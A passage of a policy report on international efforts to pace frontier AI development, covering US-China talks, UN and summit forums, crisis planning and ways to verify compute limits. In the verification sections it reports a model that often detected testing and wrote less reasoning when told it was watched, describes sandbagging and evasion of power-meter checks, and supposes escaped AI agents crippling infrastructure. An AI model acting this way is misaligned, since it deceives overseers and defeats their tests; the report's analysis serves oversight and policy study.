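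Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw room for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. Events in November fit this view. In one week, Washington tightened its chip rules, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the two presidents embraced at an airport but announced nothing in writing about the pace of AI.

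Others see the talks as a first step. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular meetings where technical experts share research on risks without negotiating. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust. The proposal would keep export controls out of these talks so that a dispute about chips would not have to stop them.

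The record since 2023 partly supports both views. The Geneva talks led to the Lima statement within six months, which shows that talks can produce a commitment, at least an easy one. But the process then stopped for 18 months and had to restart with new people in different ministries. The September agreement is more practical than the Lima statement because two governments can test a channel to see whether anyone answers. Trust may take years to build, however, which would be too slow to prevent the dangerous swarm of agents that Amodei fears.

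Some next steps don't require any trust. Bresnick suggests that each country consider how to reduce the risks within its own system. An American law requiring companies to report serious incidents would be useful even if China refused to talk. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one of them, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Trump would have to concede much less to accept a reporting law than to accept a pause, but he would still have to sign it, and he has said that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

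## What the United Nations, summits and other groups of states can do

The United States and China have negotiated over AI without the other countries that would share the consequences. Those countries can take part in several other forums, most of them founded since 2023. None of the new forums can order a laboratory to slow down, and only the UN Security Council could make a rule that binds every state.

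| Forum | Members | What it can do | On the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish evidence | Capabilities are advancing faster than governance |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Discuss | A co-chair warned against stopping innovation |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Issue declarations, collect promises | In 2024, 16 companies promised to stop if they could not contain a model's risks |
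| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Compare tests | No known position |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China | Promote cooperation | Wants "healthy and orderly development" |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agree on non-binding goals by consensus | Britain wants common safety standards in 2027 |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five with a veto | Bind all UN members | No decision |

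### The UN's scientists and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution in 2025. The panel's 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve as individuals, not for their governments. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that safeguards are falling behind but cannot recommend a slower pace.

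In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but may get it too late to decide. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and some models may detect when someone is testing them.

The panel faces this dilemma too. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would complete tasks three to eight times as long after a year. The panel will publish its first full report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), but the panel also publishes short briefs. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, notes that one of these briefs described the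 Hugging Face breach just as the General Assembly opened in September.

The panel is most useful for pacing AI development as a source of facts that rival states can share. American and Chinese scientists have now endorsed the same assessment of the danger, though neither government has to accept it.

The Global Dialogue meets yearly, and its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to comply with international human rights law, while the main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, did not mention human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* finds that delegates said little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace. The theme they shared most was universal access to AI.

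*UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue, said that AI was advancing faster than governments could respond but that they should not "stop the innovation", according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026).

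Slowing frontier AI development need not conflict with widening access, because a limit on the next generation of models would leave today's models available. But governments that came to Geneva to ask for more AI would need persuading, especially if the limit took effect before they had caught up. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. It covers only civilian AI, so the military fears that drive much of the race are outside its scope.

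### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The summit also led to a regular scientific review. Its 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

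The summits came closest to pacing AI development in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to set a limit on the risk they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. However, each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models have reached it, and nobody can punish a company that breaks its promise.

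Later summits gave safety less attention and dropped the word from their names. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley became the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In India that month, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

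A government can organize a summit quickly. Britain, for example, announced the Bletchley meeting five months before it took place. But each host chooses a new agenda, and no permanent staff check whether anyone kept the promises made at the previous summit.

The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, has permanent staff. Ten institutes began working together in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Members run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results differ. Any limit based on capability would need this kind of common measurement. The institutes generally depend on companies for access to their models. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes.

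### The new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States did not join.

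Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, reports that he also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and called for AI to remain under human control. News reports of the agreement describe its aims but mention no inspectors, penalties or limits on development.

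China is WAICO's only known founding member near the frontier of AI. WAICO could therefore spread Chinese models and training widely, but it would struggle to slow anyone down. Its other members have little frontier development to give up, and many hope for Chinese technology, so they are unlikely to press China for restraint.

### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the meeting France called in September 2026 was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face's Delangue spoke there.

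Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support. Zee News reports that he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying countries of dangerous incidents. None of the four is a limit on the pace of AI development, although he had called for slower progress 11 days earlier. But states would need the common tests and the ways to assess models and verify commitments before they could rely on such a limit.

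Altman told the Council that AI companies were not necessarily locked into a race, had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again. Bengio also regards the race as a choice. OpenAI's pauses that summer support Altman's claim that companies had slowed down before, but his statement that they would do so again was a voluntary promise. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, Altman also planned to ask for common benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do and how well companies' safeguards work.

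Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and said that worries about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", as Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports. He wanted each country to regulate for itself and share good practice. The Hungarian site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports his reason, which is that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. This is the panel's evidence dilemma, and Kratsios resolves it in favour of waiting. Whether waiting is sensible or dangerous depends on how easily mistakes with AI can be corrected. Two days later his government announced its incident channel with China, so it accepts some international agreements even though it objects to global bodies.

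China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also attacked technological "cliques" and urged countries to promote open models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as willing to accept international oversight within the UN.

China may be less willing to cooperate than its public statements suggest. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its confidential model weights and training methods. Emergency mechanisms would deal with accidents without limiting development. Open models would make emergencies harder to handle, since a developer cannot recall a model that others have already copied.

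The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that his country would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards to make AI development safe, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 is far smaller than the UN but includes the United States, China and most other large economies. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block the standards. Britain's record at home is also weak. Wilkinson and colleagues note that its government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

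Unlike the other forums, the UN Security Council can make decisions that all UN members must obey. It could not impose a slower pace on either AI power, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions, as can Russia, Britain and France. But if the United States and China agreed on a rule and no other permanent member vetoed it, the Council could extend it to every state. It did something similar in 2004, when it ordered all states, including those that had never signed the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep these weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would be well suited to the same approach.

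### Inclusion against speed

Suppose a government proposes two rules for training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Outside experts must review the safety of each run before it starts, and a developer must wait six months between runs.

The General Assembly could approve a plan to pace AI development by international consultation by a majority vote, but the vote would bind nobody. Supporters could write a treaty instead, which would bind only the states that joined it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A treaty that neither country joined would cover at most 10% of that computing power.

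Requiring consensus would bring in the United States and China but also give every small state a veto. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible". As a rough illustration, if the United States and China were each 50% likely to accept the rules, every other member were 99% likely to, and all decided independently, the chance of consensus would be about 4%.

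| Who has to agree | Chance that all of them do | Computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 25% | 90% |
| The 21 members of the G20 | 21% | More than 90% |
| All 193 members of the UN | 4% | Nearly all |

Real governments influence one another, so the last figure is probably too low. Still, adding the rest of the G20 has little downside, while waiting for the whole world has a large one and adds little computing power.

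A deal between two states has different weaknesses. A six-month wait might delay a useful medicine for people in Kenya or Brazil, whose governments had no say in the deal. The rules could also look like a cartel, because American and Chinese companies would already have passed the threshold when their governments started to restrict crossing it. A developer might also move its next training run to a country outside the deal.

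Governments can reduce the problem by reaching agreement among a few states first and then inviting others to join. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, Soviet and British negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 joined. France and China refused, and both tested bombs in the atmosphere later in the 1960s, but the two largest programmes moved underground. A limit on training runs could start the same way, and later members could ask for something in return for joining, such as a say in where the threshold lies or a share of the computing power. Baerbock similarly said in Geneva that coalitions could act before all 193 states agreed.

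### What middle powers could bring

Middle powers such as France, Japan and Australia are wealthy and influential, but none has an AI developer comparable to the leading American and Chinese ones. Some of these countries control things that those developers need.

**Chip-making equipment** is the most powerful of these. Makers of advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and on Japanese and South Korean companies for other essential equipment, materials and memory. But an embargo would work slowly. Suppose chip factories have 300 of ASML's machines and would add 30 more next year. If ASML sold them none, they would make about 9% fewer chips next year than planned, but as many as they make now, so the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing. Refusing to repair the machines already in use would work faster.

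Either step would also seriously harm the Netherlands, which depends on the United States for its defence and whose chip-machine maker, ASML, makes part of its most advanced machines there. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines from China since 2019, helping to widen the American lead. It has never tried to slow frontier AI development by keeping them from the factories that supply American companies.

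**Data-centre sites** give their host countries little influence. About 10% of the computing power in the largest clusters is outside the United States and China. Even if all of it served American laboratories and every host switched it off, those laboratories would lose only 12% of their compute. At IFP's rate of a little over three months per doubling, that would set them back about 18 days. Sites abroad will matter more if American companies run short of electricity at home.

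**Markets** mostly affect what companies release. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess their risks and report serious incidents. A company can keep a model for its own use, as OpenAI did with the one behind the Hugging Face breach, or launch it in Europe later. Wilkinson and colleagues find that few countries have copied the EU's rules on AI, although many copied its earlier rules on technology.

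**Expertise** can give states indirect influence. Testers from Singapore or Britain could persuade a government that a model is more dangerous than it had thought, and rivals might trust a tester from a country that is not trying to win the AI race. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess frontier models. They would probably have to pool the few experts they have.

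Middle powers may not want a slower pace. President Macron told the General Assembly in September that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that France intended to take part in the race, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This is understandable, because a country with its own AI depends less on Washington or Beijing. But a new competitor can make a race more dangerous, as a fourth laboratory does in Gan's model.

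Middle powers are therefore likely to have more influence over safety tests and incident reports than over the speed of AI development. Equipment makers acting together could be an exception, if their governments were willing to oppose both AI powers at once.

### Chatham House's case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that better summits and clearer principles will not break the deadlock, because the main players' interests conflict. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty, and China will not open its laboratories to inspectors. International bodies cannot enforce rules, companies can outspend any regulator, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. Rapid progress may be possible only when the consequences of doing nothing have become too serious to ignore.

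A severe crisis could briefly change this by concentrating public attention and weakening the people and companies who normally block new rules. Whether good rules followed would depend on whether leaders described the crisis as a shared danger, whether someone had authority to act that others accepted, whether suitable institutions already existed, and whether the main states' interests were aligned.

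States should therefore prepare in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties with agreed "red lines", emergency powers for safety institutes, technical ways to shut down models, private channels between governments, and better information from companies.

The Chernobyl disaster partly supports their advice about drafts. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, and diplomats produced a binding convention on notification within five months of the explosion. But the IAEA had also published safety codes for designing and running reactors in 1978, and governments did not agree on a binding convention about reactor safety until 1994, eight years after the accident. A draft may help most when governments have to do little to comply with the rule. Neither treaty limited how many reactors a country could build. Where nuclear power slowed after Chernobyl, it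 was mostly because individual countries chose to slow it. Italy, for example, closed its plants after a 1987 referendum.

The argument was published in March, before the breaches of 2026, which were a small test of it. In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Security Council met, and Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel, but no government accepted a limit on development. Supporters of the argument can reply that the harm was too small to count as a crisis. But the incident channel suggests that the deadlock was less complete than they thought, at least for agreements that require few concessions.

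### If the crisis comes too late or makes the rivals angrier

A plan that depends on a crisis works only if the world survives the crisis and has time to respond. Suppose that unrecoverable AI disasters happen at an average rate of one every 20 years, and recoverable crises nine times as often. The chance that a recoverable crisis comes first is then 90%. If states need five months after that crisis to put effective rules in place, as they did for nuclear notification, the overall chance that they finish before an unrecoverable disaster is 88%. If they need eight years, it falls to 60%.

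In this invented example, a draft treaty that lets states act within months removes most of the danger of a slow response. Only action beforehand could reduce the 10% risk that the first crisis leaves no chance to respond. The real danger might also grow each year as AI improves, which would make delay more harmful than the example suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting, and warn that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Still, a government that dislikes regulation could easily use their argument as an excuse to do nothing until a disaster happens.

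A crisis could also speed up the race. In the earlier games, a state moves towards restraint when it learns that AI endangers its owner, and towards racing when it learns that AI is a greater prize than it had thought. States learned the first kind of lesson from Chernobyl, because the reactor harmed the country that built it. The United States learned the second kind from Sputnik and hurried to catch up. If American AI agents escaped and crippled American hospitals, the United States would have good reason to slow down. If Chinese AI agents shut down the American power grid, many Americans would conclude that their country needed better AI than China's, even if the shutdown was an accident.

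Other crises have divided governments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Washington and Beijing blamed each other for the virus, and rich countries competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues treat that response as a warning. They credit WannaCry, an attack that locked computers around the world in May 2017, with helping to clarify how states should behave online. But six weeks later NotPetya, an attack that Washington and London attributed to Russia's army, spread from Ukraine and did more damage.

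After a major AI incident, rival states' responses would depend heavily on whom they blamed in the first few days, so governments need to prepare a way to investigate as well as a treaty. They could agree now that experts from several countries, including the United States and China, would investigate any such incident together. The UN's scientific panel already has members from both countries and has written about the Hugging Face breach. But it has no power to demand a company's records, and without them investigators would have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

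## Checking that others keep the agreed pace

A laboratory that secretly exceeds the agreed pace may leave no trace that outsiders can see, unlike an AI incident, which leaves damage that investigators can examine. Before limiting its own companies, a government would want some way to learn of a rival's breach. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 do not provide one.

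### What a speed limit would measure

Nobody can measure the pace of AI development directly, so an agreement would have to limit something that tends to rise with it.

| Measure | What inspectors would count | How a laboratory could speed up within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations performed, or chips in use | Find methods that need fewer operations |
| Training runs | Runs above a set size | Do the same work in several smaller runs |
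| Tested capabilities | Scores on agreed tests | Make a model hide what it can do |
| AI's share of research | Tasks, code or decisions that AI handles | Choose the definition that gives the lowest figure |

Compute is the easiest thing to count, but a limit that covers only training would miss much of the work that speeds up AI. A company could stop training new models for six months and use the spare chips to run thousands of AI agents that look for better training methods.

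Experts disagree widely about how large a training run should be allowed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban runs above a certain size, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. A laboratory could get around a ceiling by splitting the work. If the ceiling were 10²⁶, it could do ten runs of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, each starting from the model that the previous one produced. Every run would be legal, but together they would use nine times the ceiling. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the training behind a model, including the training of the models it came from.

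Test scores are closest to what governments care about, but a laboratory can test a model only after making at least part of it, so a large jump in ability might surprise everyone. Models may also behave differently during tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less reasoning. A government that wanted to cheat could train a model to do badly on the agreed tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging.

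The share of research done by AI depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code and runs 60% of its experiments, but people choose every research question. The laboratory could truthfully report 90%, 60% or zero. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose basing pacing on this share. They want governments to specify how much automated research is likely to create severe risks, and companies to move resources away from the riskiest work once they pass that point. To check compliance, foreign inspectors would have to rely on the company's own records, which outsiders cannot easily verify.

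An agreement could combine measures that fail for different reasons, such as declared compute and model test scores. If a country's declared compute stayed flat while its models' scores rose sharply, the other side would know to ask whether the country had found much better methods or was hiding chips.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a state tries to complete one secretly in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in large training runs only about 40% of that is useful work. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the state needs

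10²⁶ / (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips

A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling raises the total per chip to about 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole site needs about 45 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes.

Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that the same capability takes a third as many operations.

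| | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| A year later | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 MW |
| Two years later | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |

After a year, the state can build the same model without breaking the rule, because the training run now falls well below the ceiling. To keep that capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the ceiling by two thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. A state could also use fewer chips for longer. Even without better algorithms, about 8,000 chips could finish the original run in a year.

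### Methods and their readiness

Most proposals combine several ways of checking, because each misses something.

| Method | How ready it is | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Governments could start one now for new chips | Chips sold before it began |
| Satellites and power records | In use now | Small or disguised sites |
| Inspectors in data centres | Governments could send them fairly quickly | What the software is doing |
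| Meters and network devices beside the chips | Perhaps months to design and build, longer to install everywhere | Some kinds of hidden work |
| New reporting features inside chips | Several years | Older chips |
| Whistleblowers | Useful now where people can speak safely | Projects in countries where they can't |
| Independent audits | Basic ones exist now | Deliberate deception |

A *chip registry* would record where every advanced chip goes after it leaves the factory. This is feasible because few companies are involved, mainly TSMC, ASML and the three that make the special memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres later.

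Chips that companies have already sold make checking difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Most of these probably do ordinary business work, but a million H100s could carry out about 30 of the forbidden runs at once.

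*Satellites* can find large data centres because the chips produce so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. In the example, satellites would probably find the 45 MW and 15 MW sites but not the 5 MW one.

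That assumes the state isn't trying to hide the site. It could put the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. It could also spread the original 32,000 chips over 32 buildings that each draw only 1.4 MW. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

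*Power records* are of limited help in identifying data centres. Steady electricity use day and night distinguishes a data centre from an office, but not from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. A rival would also need the local electricity company to hand over honest figures.

### Watching the chips that a state has declared

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

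Inspectors can count machines, examine cables and seal off equipment. They can also check the training itself. The laboratory declares and records each stage of a training run, and the inspectors rerun a random sample of stages and compare the results. If 5% of the stages are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false stage. The check shows only whether the declared work is genuine, so inspectors also have to make sure that the declaration accounts for all the chips.

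Power meters inside a data centre could help with that. When thousands of chips train a model together, they usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training even if the operator claims only to be serving customers. Over a long training run, the method catches most hidden training within a day. The best evasion the researchers found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more compute. In the example, a state that used it would need about 62,000 chips to finish in 90 days, or 174 days with the original number of chips.

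This method is promising for checking a limit on training runs. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how well such sensors can limit hidden computing when the operator is trying to deceive them. The method would also be of little use against automated research, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does.

*Reporting features inside the chips* could give more detail. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think governments could use these features fairly soon, but adding new ones would take years. Chipmakers would have to design them, and the new chips would then have to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. No one can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing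 also could not easily rule out that a reporting feature in an American chip was a spying device.

Harack and colleagues therefore see an advantage in separate devices, such as network equipment that records the traffic between chips. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could build them together or test them thoroughly. They might be ready after several months of focused work, but it is unclear how hard and expensive they would be to install in every large data centre.

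### Whistleblowers and auditors

Engineers may know things that instruments can't measure, such as whether their employer has a second, secret project. Suppose that 200 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%. That chance drops to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but fear lowers each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%. Automation would reduce this protection, because fewer people would need to know about a secret project at a laboratory that used AI agents for most of its research.

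Laws that protect whistleblowers can encourage AI workers to report violations. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites signs that such protections could win large majorities from both parties in the US Congress. But US law would not protect an engineer in Hangzhou who risked prison for talking to foreigners. An agreement that depended on whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating. Harack and colleagues would use information from staff to supplement technical checks.

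Independent auditors could examine both machines and people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving them secure access to models, training processes, records of how a company divides its compute, and staff. The audits would also cover systems that companies use only internally. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them.
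- **Level 2** gives auditors more access to confidential information and a view of the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** would require auditors to take much less on trust. At the top level they could rule out serious deception, but neither level is feasible yet.

Customers and insurers could learn a lot from the first two levels of auditing, but rival governments need something close to the fourth, because a state that breaks an agreement will probably try to deceive the auditors.

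Neither the United States nor China has auditing designed to check pace. American companies promised in September 2026 to work with independent auditors, but The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) describes a voluntary check on whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which a fast laboratory could easily pass. California's law on frontier AI goes a little further by giving government bodies the power to check companies' claims about risk, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. No outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model.

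Both governments are also short of the people and information they would need to vouch for their own companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the main American testing centre has $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share responsibility, and some lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models.

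### How quickly inspectors have to find a breach

The prospect of discovery deters cheating only if discovery comes soon enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 3 if both pace, 4 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose the two states play this game every period, and each values a payoff next period at 0.8 times the same payoff now. If either discovers that the other has cheated, both race from then on.

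A state that always paces gets 3 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.8), or 15. A state that cheats for *k* periods before its rival finds out gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards. Its total is

20 − 15 × 0.8^*k*

Cheating does not pay while this is 15 or less, which means that 0.8^*k* must be at least 1/3.

| Periods before the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
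|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 15 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 15 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 15 |

Inspectors can deter cheating if they find every breach within a time limit, which depends on how much a government values the future. If it values the next period 0.8 times as much as the current one, the limit is four periods. At 0.9 the limit is ten periods, and at 0.5 it is one.

In this example, a constant 12.5% chance of finding a breach in each period is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Inspectors would then take eight periods on average to find a breach, but they might find it in the first, and early losses count for more than late ones. A government might therefore accept fairly weak verification, provided that it is continuous.

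To detect violations quickly, inspectors must also act on slighter evidence, so they will accuse more innocent people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. If a test had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of them every year, it would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms a year, each of which could look like a rival cheating.

The calculation assumes that a state loses its advantage once its rival discovers the cheating and starts racing too. This assumption fails if the secret model gives its owner a lead that nobody can overcome. The cheating state then gets 4 in every period forever, or 20 in total, however quickly its rival finds out afterwards.

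Suppose a government that cheats has some chance of winning outright and is otherwise discovered, as before. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 58% when discovery comes after one period, or above 19% when it comes after four. If the government thinks victory is worth 100 instead of 20, these thresholds fall to about 8% and 1%. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" is therefore very hard to deter by threatening to resume the race.

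Against such a government, inspectors would need to find the forbidden run before it finished. In the compute example they would have 90 days, only a little longer than Australia went without notice of the Medicare breach. A power meter that detected the run within a day would be fast enough, but a yearly audit would not. The rival would also have to confirm the alarm and respond within those 90 days.

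### Inspection against secrecy

Inspectors who could see everything in a laboratory would find most breaches, but they would also learn how it trains its models, which government agencies use them and where its security is weak. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they examine.

Arms-control negotiators have often faced the same problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that looked very similar to a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the factory and used an X-ray machine to examine part of each missile container, which let them tell the two types apart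 without seeing the whole design. In March 1990, however, the Soviets moved three missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans scan them. Later treaties let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid what the warheads looked like.

AI is harder to inspect in this way. A banned missile differs from a permitted one in size or shape, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or recommending films. The evidence of a breach is in the code and data, which are also what the laboratory most wants to protect. A dishonest inspector is also more dangerous here than in a missile inspection, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

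Harack and colleagues propose a digital version of the covers. It uses *cryptographic commitments*, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. A commitment does not reveal the data, but if anyone later changes the data, it no longer matches. The check would work as follows:

1. While a laboratory trains a model, its chips or network devices produce commitments for the code, data and model involved. The rival government receives only the commitments.
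2. The laboratory later sends the actual material, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and now guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, so the laboratory cannot substitute an innocent training run for the real one.
4. They then test whether the run obeyed the rules. The rival can keep its tests secret, and only the result leaves the building.

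Washington could in principle learn that a Chinese training run stayed below the agreed limit without learning the researchers' methods, but both governments would have to inspect the hardware at every relevant site and make sure that no chips were used outside the system. The neutral data centre would also be an extraordinary target for spies, because it would process both countries' most valuable secrets.

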